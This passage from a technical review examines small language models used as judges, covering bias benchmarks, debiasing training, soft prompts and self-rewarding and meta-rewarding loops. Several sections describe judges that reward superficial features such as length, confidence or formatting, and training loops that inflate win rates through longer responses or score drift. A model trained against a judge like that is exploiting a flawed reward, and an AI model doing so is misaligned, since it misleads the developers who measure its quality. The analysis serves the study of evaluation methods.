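On most of these tests, telling the judge which quality to look for changed its accuracy by less than five points, usually for the worse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges had lost their general ability to follow instructions. On SALAD-Bench, however, instructions about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it could still use some new instructions.

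Other changes to the prompt didn't help either. JudgeLM-7B and PandaLM-7B kept to their usual output format when asked to reason first. Adding example judgments lowered JudgeLM-7B's accuracy on PandaLM's set from 68.2% to 41.1%. GPT-4's score on that set also fell by 11 points with examples, so the problem isn't limited to fine-tuned judges.

In the final version of their paper, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested whether JudgeLM-7B would improve if its training examples put the explanation before the scores. Its accuracy on SALAD-Bench was 75.2%, compared with 85.6% for a version trained without explanations. When OpenAI's stronger o1 model wrote the explanations, accuracy fell further, to 72.4%. This fits the finding that small judges' scores tend to get worse when they reason first, and it suggests that imitating good reasoning is not enough to fix that.

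### Whether these judges are only classifiers

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turned the judges into classifiers that recognise patterns in one kind of data. To test this, they trained three models on each judge's training data: Vicuna 7B writing its verdicts as text, Vicuna 7B with a new output layer like a reward head, and DeBERTa, an older kind of language model about a twentieth of the size.

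On JudgeLM's test set, the three models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's set, where many items were too long for it. Doing well on a test that such a small model can pass is poor evidence that a 7-billion-parameter judge has learned what makes a response good.

On Prometheus's test set, the three models' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.95 or more) than with GPT-4's (about 0.63). Some of that gap comes from GPT-4's inconsistency, since its new scores correlated at only 0.74 with the GPT-4 labels in the test set. The comparison supports the idea that all three models learned the same patterns, but it overstates how much those patterns differed from their teacher model's judgments.

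#### Using the judge's confidence

A judge with a narrow range is still useful if a developer can tell when an item falls outside it. Huang and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one token:

entropy = −Σ p(v) × log p(v), summed over every possible next token v

The entropy is 0.33 if a judge gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 if it gives each 0.5. The researchers average the entropy over the judgment and subtract the base model's average. The difference should reflect the confidence the judge gained from fine-tuning.

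On PandaLM's test set, JudgeLM-7B was right on 79.8% of the half where it was most confident by this measure, compared with 67.5% of a random half. When GPT-4 judged the less confident half, overall accuracy reached 75.1%, close to the 75.8% for using GPT-4 on everything. A developer building preference pairs could instead discard the less confident half, which would keep the judging local but might remove the more unusual prompts.

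### Measuring sensitivity to bias

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou and colleagues present JudgeBiasBench, which tests judges for twelve kinds of bias. They took pairs of responses that people had already compared and added a misleading feature to each pair. For seven kinds, a language model rewrote the worse response to add a feature such as greater length, more confidence or more attractive formatting, and removed that feature from the better one. For the others, they swapped the order of the responses, added a claim that 90% of people preferred the worse response, or attributed the better response to someone of a stated gender or race.

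Bias sensitivity is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. If a judge is right on 80 pairs and the change makes it wrong on 20 of them, its bias sensitivity is 25%. A judge guessing at random would score about 50%, so ordinary inconsistency also raises the figure.

The accuracies after the change for JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2 in this table come from the published counts of changed verdicts.

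| Judge | Base model | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, untrained | – | 22.2% | 75.8% | 65.5% |
| Selene Mini 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.9% | 75.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | – | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | – | 31.6% | 71.2% | 56.9% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Vicuna | 31.6% | 53.4% | 42.7% |
| Auto-J-13B | Llama 2 Chat | 38.5% | 65.6% | 44.5% |
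| Prometheus-2-7B | Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 66.1% | 46.1% |

The three older fine-tuned judges did worse on this measure than Qwen2.5-7B, which had no training for judging. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may encourage reliance on superficial features. The comparison can't establish this, because Qwen2.5-7B is newer and stronger than the judges' base models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Testing each judge against its own base model would separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the base model.

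JudgeLM-7B's main problem was its low accuracy on the original pairs, only 53.4%. It lost 11 points after the changes, about as many as Qwen2.5-7B. Training on swapped pairs also didn't remove its position bias. When the better response moved from first to second place, 31.5% of its correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 30.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Prometheus-2-7B was most sensitive to added detail, such as extra figures and technical terms (68.6%, compared with 15.9% for Qwen2.5-7B), and to a confident tone (68.4%, compared with 23.3%).

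#### Reward heads

Misleading features also affected reward heads, although swapped order and false claims about popularity can't. On the nine remaining kinds of bias, the Skywork-V2 head on Llama 3.1 8B had a sensitivity of 11.4%, compared with 24.6% for prompted Qwen2.5-7B. But attractive formatting reversed 20.4% of the Skywork-V2 head's correct verdicts. The head that Malik and colleagues trained on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was as accurate as the Skywork-V2 head on the original pairs, at about 83%, but its sensitivity was about twice as high (23.3%).

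Putting a statement of race, such as "I am black", before a response that had nothing to do with race reversed 21.1% of the Skywork-V2 head's correct verdicts and 39.3% of the other head's. Zhou and colleagues treat this as bias against social groups, but a judge might mark down any irrelevant opening. Testing an equally irrelevant sentence about something else would have helped to separate the two effects.

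### Training a judge to ignore misleading features

Zhou and colleagues then trained judges to resist these biases. Starting from a public collection of preference pairs, they had GPT-4o write additional wrong responses with subtle errors and a misleading feature, such as a confident tone. GPT-4o then checked whether the original chosen response was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed this check.

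For judges that write their verdicts, they first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a small set of GPT-4o's reasoning, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. For reward heads, they compared the chosen response with all the rejected ones at once:

loss = −log [exp(s(chosen) / τ) / Σ exp(s(response) / τ)]

The sum covers the chosen response and every rejected one, s is the head's score, and τ is a setting, here 0.5. Suppose the chosen response scores 1.0, an ordinary rejected response 0.5, and a confident but wrong one 0.8. The chosen response's share of the total is 0.49 and the loss is 0.71. Without the confident but wrong response, the share would be 0.73 and the loss 0.31. Training most strongly lowers the score of the highest-scoring rejected response, here the confident but wrong one.

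The table compares this with the researchers' ordinary training on the same base models.

| Judge | Training | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Against bias | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward head | Ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
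| Qwen2.5-7B, reward head | Against bias | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward head | Ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward head | Against bias | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 56.6% |

Sensitivity fell by about half for the written verdicts and by about two-thirds for the reward heads. But all three judges were more accurate on the pairs with added misleading features than on the original pairs. A judge that ignored the features would have been about equally accurate on both. These judges probably learned to treat the features as signs of a bad response, since the worse response has the misleading feature in most of the added training examples and most of the test. The altered pairs don't seem easier in themselves, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell slightly on them, from 83.9% to 81.8%.

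A judge that penalises detail or confidence would underrate thorough responses. Any such harm was limited, since results on other test sets mostly changed by only a few points. Accuracy on JudgeBench fell in all three comparisons, though each drop could be chance. Adding more of the misleading examples made the written judge worse in general. When it was trained on equal numbers of misleading examples and ordinary pairs, its score on RMB fell to 53.2%, compared with 61.6% for ordinary training.

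### Newer judges trained on broader data

The usual reply to these criticisms is that the early judges had weak base models and narrow training data. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues write that fine-tuning is often preferable to prompting a leading model, because it produces smaller judges that perform better and are more resistant to common biases. Atla's Selene Mini, Salesforce's SFR-Judge and the CompassJudger series are newer small judges trained on several judging tasks instead of one.

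Zhou and colleagues' results allow an independent comparison of Selene Mini with its base model. A verdict in this table counts as correct only if the judge was right both times when shown the two responses in each order.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Selene Mini 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 62.2% | 80.2% | 59.5% |
| RMB | 57.0% | 60.6% | 64.2% |
| RM-Bench | 50.8% | 58.0% | 61.7% |
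| JudgeBench | 30.3% | 24.9% | 45.4% |

Selene Mini improved on Llama 3.1 8B in three of the four tests, by 18 points on RewardBench and by much less on the other two. Qwen 3 8B, which was not trained as a judge, beat Selene Mini on every test except RewardBench. Choosing a newer base model may therefore help as much as fine-tuning an older one.

Fine-tuning also helps less with bias than it appears to. Selene Mini's bias sensitivity was almost eight points lower than that of its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but both models lost about 14 points of accuracy when the researchers added misleading features. Llama 3.1 8B changed more of its verdicts, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so Selene Mini's advantage was mostly that its verdicts were more consistent.

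Fine-tuning on a teacher's labels can still make a judge agree more with people, as fine-tuning on GPT-4's labels did for Qwen2.5-7B in the *JudgeLRM* experiment described in the section on reasoning.

### Learning from people's ratings with a soft prompt

A developer who has human ratings can train a judge on them instead of on a stronger model's labels. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) does this with a soft prompt, which leaves the judge's parameters unchanged. A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers, and a soft prompt is a set of extra lists, placed before the text, that don't stand for any words. Training adjusts these extra lists to make the model's ratings match people's.

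The researchers used 32 such lists. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, less than 0.002% of the model's size. They trained separate soft prompts for bias, toxicity and personalisation on 9,615 shopping chatbot responses, which three people had each rated from 1 to 5, and tested the prompts on another 1,941.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for worse than chance. With a short rubric for toxicity, Qwen3.5-9B scored −0.40 and Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.54. Llama scored low partly because it applied the scale backwards, since 5 meant "not toxic". Reversing its ratings would have raised its score to 0.39.

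The scores rose to 0.76 and 0.64 when the models were given the human raters' longer guideline. This is worth trying before any training, although longer instructions had mixed effects on bias and personalisation. Soft prompts did better still. With them, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.75 on toxicity, and Qwen3.5-9B beat two commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities.

The commercial models had only the short rubric and no examples, so the comparison favours the soft prompts. Janusko and colleagues also used test-set results to choose the better of two starting points for each soft prompt, though Qwen3.5-9B's scores varied little between training runs. People's toxicity ratings were mostly 4 or 5, so a soft prompt could score much better by learning which ratings are common.

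The training also carried over to ToxiGen, a collection of short texts from outside online shopping, where the soft prompts trained on chatbot responses raised agreement for every model. Agreement reached 0.62 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B, lower than on the original data but far higher than without the soft prompts.

### Judging the base model's own responses

None of these studies had a fine-tuned judge grade responses from its own base model, and there are good reasons to doubt that the reported gains would carry over fully to that task. JudgeLM's training pairs came from 11 models of unequal ability, so a judge could often agree with GPT-4's judgments by recognising the style of the better model. That clue is largely missing when one model wrote every response. Fine-tuning on judgments also adds little of the knowledge that the base model lacked when it wrote its answers.

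The closest evidence supports these doubts. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested trained judges on responses from a single model, half of the small judges did worse than using the default response. JudgeBench also pairs responses from a single model, and it is the only one of the four tests above on which Selene Mini scored below its base model. The five-point difference could be due to chance, but Selene Mini's 18-point gain on RewardBench did not carry over to JudgeBench.

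Reinforcement learning gave a better result on JudgeBench, where Zhou and colleagues' ordinary training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 37.1% to 53.4%, counting only pairs it judged correctly in both orders. Some of this gain probably came from verdicts changing less often when the order was swapped, as it did for J1.

When a model judges its own responses during repeated training, those responses change after every round, so a judge fine-tuned at the start may gradually become less suited to them. Singh and colleagues study whether a judge trained on current models' responses will still work on those of future models, and on questions it hasn't seen before.

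A developer who wants to try a fine-tuned judge should train it on pairs of the model's own responses, labeled by a stronger model or by people. Using only the model's own responses removes the easy differences in style between models. The judge should be a separate copy, because training for one narrow task can damage a model's other abilities. A soft prompt makes a second copy unnecessary, since the same model can write responses without it and judge them with it. But the soft prompt may stop working well once training changes the model's parameters, and Janusko and colleagues didn't test whether a soft prompt trained for one model works with another.

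## Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding

In self-rewarding, one model both answers and grades, so each round of training also changes the judge, whereas a separate fine-tuned judge stays fixed as the model it grades changes. Researchers hope that a model that answers better will also grade better, and that its better grades will improve the next round. This method has raised the benchmark scores of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but there is little evidence that the models became better judges. In one replication, most of the gain disappeared after the first round.

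### What the original experiment showed

Much of the judging ability in the first self-rewarding experiment came from human rankings. Yuan and colleagues built their 1,630 grading examples from Open Assistant, a public collection in which people wrote and ranked several responses to each prompt. The rankings had no scores or explanations, so Llama 2 70B, which had so far been trained only to follow instructions, wrote both. The researchers kept only the gradings that put the responses in the same order as the human rankings. They also discarded some that gave the most common score, 4, so that the model wouldn't learn to give it too often.

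Before training on these examples, the model put 65.1% of held-out pairs in the same order as people did. This rose to 78.7% after training, 80.4% after one round of self-judging and 81.7% after two. The human-ranked examples therefore account for 13.6 of the 16.6 points gained. The other three points could be due to chance, because the held-out set covers only about 190 prompts.

Llama 2 70B Chat wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared versions of the model being trained, saved during each round, to help the researchers decide when to stop. With this outside judge, they could end a round before the model's own grades did much harm.

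Win rates rose in most prompt categories but not in mathematics or logical reasoning, so Yuan and colleagues think the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 31.9% over the two rounds of self-judging.

### How meta-rewarding works

Self-rewarding trains a model on pairs of responses, so any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds pairs of judgments to the training data. The model also acts as a meta-judge, deciding which of two judgments of the same response is more accurate.

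The researchers started from the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B and fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples. Each round then used 5,000 new prompts:

1. The model writes seven responses to each prompt.
2. It grades every response 11 times on the five-point rubric, and a program averages the readable scores. These averages decide the chosen and rejected responses, with the length control described under length bias.
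3. For each prompt, the program selects the response whose 11 scores vary most, since that is where the judge is least certain.
4. The meta-judge reads the prompt, that response, the rubric and two of the judgments, explains which judgment follows the rubric better, and names a winner. It compares every pair of judgments in both orders.
5. The program turns the wins into one score per judgment. The judgment with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the judgment with the lowest score the rejected one.
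6. DPO trains the model on the response pairs and the judgment pairs together.

This takes a lot of computation. Eleven judgments form 55 pairs, and comparing each pair in both orders takes 110 comparisons. Each prompt needs 7 responses, 77 judgments and 110 comparisons, and a full round needs about 970,000 generated texts.

#### Allowing for position

The meta-judge may favour the judgment in one position, so the program gives less credit for a win in the position that wins more often:

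credit for a win in first position = wins in second position / all wins

credit for a win in second position = wins in first position / all wins

If the judgment shown first wins 60% of comparisons, a win in first position counts as 0.4 and a win in second position counts as 0.6, so a judgment that wins in both positions scores 1.

The program then finds the scores that best fit all the wins, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward head. The paper calls these Elo scores, after the chess rating system.

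The weights can't recover a preference that position bias has hidden. If the meta-judge picks whichever judgment comes first, each judgment wins once in first position and earns 0.4, so the pair ties, as it would with equal weights. The weights do affect how much such ties count relative to other comparisons, and they matter when only one of the two orders produces a readable verdict.

The meta-judge also tended to prefer longer judgments, so the researchers dropped pairs whose chosen judgment was longer than 1,100 characters in the first round or 1,000 in the second.

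### Better benchmark scores

The table compares meta-rewarding with ordinary self-rewarding, both starting from the same model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. Arena-Hard is a set of harder prompts.

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
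| After the grading examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

Llama 3 8B improved a great deal with either method. SPPO, a similar method that gets its labels from an external reward model, reached 38.8% on AlpacaEval 2 from the same starting model. Its reward model was trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data.

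Self-judging alone raised scores by less than the headline increase from 22.9% to 39.4%. The original model scored 24.6% when the researchers tested it themselves, and the grading examples raised scores before self-judging began, accounting for 3.6 of the 8.5 points gained on Arena-Hard.

It is less clear how much the meta-judge added. After three rounds, the two methods were within one point of each other on both tests. Meta-rewarding's lead of almost four points on AlpacaEval 2 appeared only in the fourth round, when neither method was training the judge. A better judge from the earlier rounds could have caused that lead, but the two methods also used different length-control settings in that round. On Arena-Hard, the final gap of 1.8 points is smaller than each score's margin of error, which is about two points.

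Unlike the training prompts, MT-Bench includes follow-up questions. Meta-rewarding raised the score for answers to first questions from 8.32 to 8.74 out of ten, but the score for answers to follow-up questions barely changed, from 7.91 to 7.84. With self-rewarding, the final scores were 8.38 for first questions and 7.68 for follow-ups.

GPT-4 models judged the responses in all three tests, and the paper reports no comparison by human judges. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning a style that GPT-4 models rate highly.

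### Little evidence of better judging

The researchers tested the judge in three ways. The first test used 170 pairs of the original model's responses on which GPT-4 had given the same verdict regardless of which response came first. In the second, each judge graded seven responses to a prompt and picked the best and worst, and GPT-4 then compared those two. The third used human rankings of responses from Open Assistant.

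| Stage | 170 fixed pairs, GPT-4 | Self-chosen pairs, GPT-4, ties removed | Human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 62.8% |
| After the grading examples | 51.5% | 73.5% | 63.2% |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 56.5% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 52.7% | 60.0% | 64.1% |
| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 55.7% | 72.7% | 60.2% |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 53.0% | 78.4% | 61.5% |
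| Meta-rewarding, round 1 | 56.5% | 68.8% | 57.7% |
| Meta-rewarding, round 2 | 55.1% | 72.3% | 66.6% |
| Meta-rewarding, round 3 | 58.6% | 76.8% | 63.4% |
| Meta-rewarding, round 4 | 57.4% | 79.3% | 63.0% |

The fixed pairs give the fairest comparison because every judge saw the same ones. Agreement with GPT-4 rose from 55.95% to 57.44% with meta-rewarding, a difference of two or three pairs. The standard error of each figure is about 3.8 points, so the difference is too small to show that the judge improved. After round 2, the last round in which the researchers trained the judge, agreement was slightly lower than at the start.

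On the self-chosen pairs, agreement rose from 61% to 79%, but the model had already reached 73.5% before any self-judging, and ordinary self-rewarding reached 78% without any judge training. The paper highlights meta-rewarding's 12-point lead after round 2, but that lead had shrunk to one point by round 4.

Each judge also chose its own pairs for this test, so it could raise its score by picking responses that were easier to tell apart. That would be useful in training, but it wouldn't mean the judge was more accurate on a given pair. The figures with and without ties imply that about half the pairs were ties, probably because GPT-4 changed its verdict when the responses swapped places. If ties count as half right, agreement rose from 55.8% to 64.5% with meta-rewarding and to 64.4% with self-rewarding.

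The model's agreement with human rankings rose to 66.6% after two rounds of meta-rewarding, then fell to 63.0%, almost exactly where it began. The researchers suggest that the model's responses had become less like the human-written ones in this test, so practice in judging its own responses no longer helped it judge those.

The human-ranked grading examples also helped this model far less, raising its agreement with people by 0.4 points, compared with 13.6 for Llama 2 70B. Model size may not explain the difference, because Llama 3 8B had already learned to follow instructions and the researchers fine-tuned it on the examples with a learning rate about a hundred times lower than Yuan and colleagues used. The training may therefore have changed it very little.

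#### How a weak judge could still help

The responses improved even though the judge agreed with GPT-4 on only 56% of the fixed pairs. This was possible partly because each round paired the best and worst of seven responses, so the labels were probably more accurate than on the fixed pairs. Each round also covered thousands of prompts, so random errors could cancel out.

A less encouraging explanation is that the judge consistently rewarded something other than quality. If it gave higher scores to responses with a confident opening or a tidy list, and GPT-4 did too, training would raise the win rate whether or not the responses became more useful. GPT-4's verdicts can't show which explanation is right, but a blind comparison by people could.

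### How the meta-judge failed

The meta-judge became much more biased after one round of training. The table shows how often it preferred a judgment because of its score or position.

| Preference | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| The judgment shown first, when scores were equal | 47.8% | 87.8% |
| The judgment shown first, when scores differed | 41.1% | 56.2% |

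By the second round, the meta-judge almost always preferred the judgment with the higher score. Suppose a response deserves a 3 and its judgments range from 2 to 5. A meta-judge that favours high scores marks the 5 as chosen and the 2 as rejected, although the 2 is closer to the correct score. DPO then trains the judge to give higher scores.

When the scores were equal, the meta-judge picked the first judgment 87.8% of the time. To reach that rate, it must have picked whichever judgment came first, in both orders, for at least three-quarters of those pairs. Its choices on those pairs therefore don't show which judgment is better.

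The judge's average score for the same set of responses rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. With scores this close to the maximum, good and excellent responses become harder to tell apart. The judge partly made up for this by giving scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, even though the rubric asks for whole points.

The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they say position bias in the meta-judge prevented further improvement in the third. In the last two rounds, the model trained only on pairs of responses, as in ordinary self-rewarding.

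Nothing in the loop shows what score a response deserved. The same model writes the response, grades it and grades the grading, so the same mistake can pass through every step. If the judge misses an incorrect date, the meta-judge probably won't mark the judgment down for it.

#### Judgments with a known answer

One way to avoid this is to train the judge on pairs of responses where the better one is known, like those used for J1 in the section on reasoning. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3 70B in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, using answers to altered instructions as the worse responses. The judge wrote up to 15 judgments of each pair, and the researchers kept one that picked the better response. They fine-tuned the original model on these judgments, then repeated the process with the improved judge.

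After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3% without human preference labels. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The largest gain was on RewardBench's hard chat pairs (58.9% to 84.2%), which resemble the training pairs. J1 showed much the same pattern.

### Self-rewarding with Mistral 7B

Ordinary self-rewarding worked much less well in another test near this size. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds on two versions of Mistral 7B: a base model they had fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, and Mistral's own instruction-trained version. Both first learned to grade from example judgments. Each round used 4,000 prompts with four responses each. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.

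| Model | Stage | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | Before | 10.7% | 6.4% | 965 |
| Mistral 7B, base | Round 1 | 12.6% | 7.3% | 1,027 |
| Mistral 7B, base | Round 2 | 11.4% | 7.6% | 1,125 |
| Mistral 7B, base | Round 3 | 10.7% | 7.2% | 1,192 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Before | 23.5% | 16.1% | 1,549 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Round 1 | 26.7% | 26.1% | 1,916 |
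| Mistral 7B Instruct | Round 2 | 24.8% | 27.2% | 2,446 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Round 3 | 24.0% | 28.4% | 2,871 |

Both models gained two or three points in the first round and then lost most or all of the gain. The Instruct model's ordinary win rate kept rising, but its responses also almost doubled in length. Self-rewarding would have looked successful to someone who checked only the ordinary win rate.

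Judging accuracy probably explains part of this. When the judge gave the two responses in a RewardBench pair different scores, the base version was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and the Instruct version about 60%.

Llama 3 8B gained ten points over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, so small size alone doesn't rule out success. That experiment used seven responses per prompt instead of four, averaged 11 gradings and started from a stronger model. It also filtered out long responses in the first round. No published comparison varies these one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

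### Using the preference that DPO implies

A model trained with DPO has a second way to rank responses, which doesn't involve writing a verdict. DPO raises the probability of chosen responses relative to a reference copy of the model, so the size of that change acts as a score:

implied reward = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

Here β is the setting that limits drift from the reference model. The full formula has another term, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how the responses rank. If training made response A four times as probable and response B twice as probable, A has the higher implied reward. The comparison needs no rubric and avoids position bias.

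In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) recommend the implied reward for models of about 7 billion parameters, which they consider too weak to follow a grading prompt reliably. Zhou and colleagues' results support this recommendation for the base version of Mistral 7B. After three rounds, labels from the implied reward gave a length-controlled win rate of 14.2%, compared with 10.7% for labels from the written judge.

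The drawback is that the labels are circular. Training has already moved the model towards the response with the higher implied reward, and more training on that label moves it further the same way. Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between labelling and training converges, but not that it converges on a better model.

#### Learning less from uncertain labels

*CREAM* aims to limit the damage from preference pairs whose two responses are about equally good. The labels on these pairs are close to arbitrary, but standard DPO treats them as certain.

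Wang and colleagues estimate how far to trust the labels by comparing the current model with the version from the previous round. Both rank the same responses by implied reward. If they order five of the six pairs among four responses the same way, for example, the consistency is 5/6, or 0.83. The training loss then includes the reversed label too:

loss = C × DPO loss for the label + (1 − C) × DPO loss for the reversed label

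C is the consistency rate, and P is the probability, under the model's implied rewards, that the label is right. The mixed loss changes the weight on the pair's gradient from 1 − P to C − P. At the start of a round P is 0.5, so a C of 0.83 reduces the weight from 0.5 to 0.33. The weight falls to zero when P reaches 0.83. If C is 0.5, the weight is zero from the start and the model learns nothing from the pair.

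Wang and colleagues report that this improved both consistency and performance over ordinary self-rewarding. The method should help most with pairs of responses that are too close in quality to rank reliably. It is less likely to catch errors that the current and previous models share, because the current model was trained from the previous one and will have kept most of what that model learned.

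#### When the two judgments disagree

Zhou and colleagues compared Mistral 7B's written judgments with the same model's implied reward during self-rewarding. The two disagreed on about half the pairs in every round, as would be expected if they were unrelated. If the comparison counted equal written scores as disagreements, the true disagreement rate is lower.

The written judge and the implied reward disagreed on 48% to 50% of pairs, even when the model had just trained on them. The implied reward normally stays close to the labels used in training, and those labels came from the written judge one round earlier. The disagreement therefore suggests that the written judge's verdicts had changed since then.

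Zhou and colleagues use the two methods to check each other. For the written judge, they average the probability of each verdict over two prompts and both response orders. When one method is more than 70% confident, training pushes the other towards it. DPO uses only pairs on which both methods currently agree, and the labels are updated at every training step instead of once per round. They also adjust for length to counter the preference for longer responses.

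The next table compares this with other sources of labels for the base version of Mistral 7B.

| Source of labels | Length-controlled win rate before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Written judge | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Implied reward | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| Skywork reward head, 8B | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| Both methods, trained to agree | 10.8% | 24.9% |

With Mistral 7B Instruct, the combined method raised the win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%.

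Filtering by agreement makes sense because two judges that are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors agree on 52% of pairs and are right on 69% of those. But training them to agree makes their errors less independent, so agreement becomes weaker evidence that a label is right. Still, Zhou and colleagues found that the agreed labels for the Instruct version became more accurate on RewardBench over the rounds.

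Agreement may not be the main reason for the large improvement. The combined method also used pairwise probabilities instead of the self-rewarding baseline's written scores, balanced the response order, adjusted for length and kept its labels up to date. Removing one component at a time from the last round lowered the win rate by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. More accurate labels can't be the whole explanation either, since the method beat a reward head trained on external preference data, though that head may have done worse than usual because it wasn't trained on Mistral's responses.

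### Training on the probability of "Yes"

Garg and colleagues tested whether the "Yes" method from the section on scoring formats can train a model. Mistral 7B Instruct wrote four responses to each of 4,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the responses with the highest and lowest probabilities of "Yes", then trained the model on these pairs for one round with DPO. For comparison, they trained other copies on labels from written scores and from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward head.

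| Test | Before training | Probability of "Yes" | Written scores | Reward head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 29.8 | 34.6 | 31.2 | 30.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.4 | 82.2 | 77.0 | 85.2 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 68.0 | 78.2 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 35.8 | 37.6 | 33.0 | 41.0 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 40.1 | 39.2 | 29.3 | 31.7 |
| Average | 50.8 | 54.4 | 48.0 | 53.1 |

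The paper reports 53.5 as the average before training, but that figure leaves out IFEval. With IFEval included, the average is 50.8, so the "Yes" method raised it by 3.5 points rather than by less than one.

Most of that gain comes from AlpacaEval, the only one of the five tests in which another model judges open-ended responses. Its ten-point rise is too large to be chance with 500 prompts, but the results don't include response lengths, so longer responses may account for some of the rise. The changes on ARC-Easy, MMLU and IFEval could all be chance, and so could the larger one on BBH.

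Training on the "Yes" labels gave about the same result as training on the reward head's labels. The two averages differ by 1.3 points, entirely because of IFEval, where the reward head's labels lowered the score more. This is encouraging for self-judging, but it comes from one training run and a single round. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Mistral 7B gained most in its first round of self-rewarding, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen in a second or third.

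### Adding one answer from a stronger model

Small judges do much better with a reference answer, and a stronger model can supply one for each prompt. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose this for organisations that run small models on their own hardware. They say that purely self-driven training signals are often unstable and prone to drift.

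The stronger model answers each prompt once. The small model then writes several responses and scores each one using the stronger model's answer as a reference. For 4,000 prompts with four responses each, this takes 4,000 calls to the stronger model, compared with 16,000 if the stronger model scored every response.

The small model also scores the reference answer itself. Let r be a response's score minus the reference answer's score. Each response then gets a weight:

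weight ∝ sigmoid(γ × r) × exp(r / τ)

The settings γ and τ control how sharply the weights favour the best responses. With both at 1, three responses that score 0.5, 1 and 2 points below the reference get weights of about 67%, 29% and 5%. Training moves the model's probabilities for the three responses towards those weights. A response almost as good as the best one therefore keeps a substantial share of the probability, whereas ordinary preference pairs might have marked it as rejected.

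Kou and colleagues report that their method gives better results in writing, mathematics and image captioning than imitating the stronger model's answers or having that model judge the responses. They also prove that the weights rank the responses in the same order as the small model's scores. The proof doesn't show that those scores are right, and a small model that can't follow the reference solution to a mathematics problem may still rank its own attempts wrongly.

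### Judging by a written constitution

In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles before any responses are compared. Anthropic developed the method with a model of about 52 billion parameters. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried it with Llama 3 8B, but GPT-4o chose between the responses, so the experiment tests self-criticism more than self-judging.

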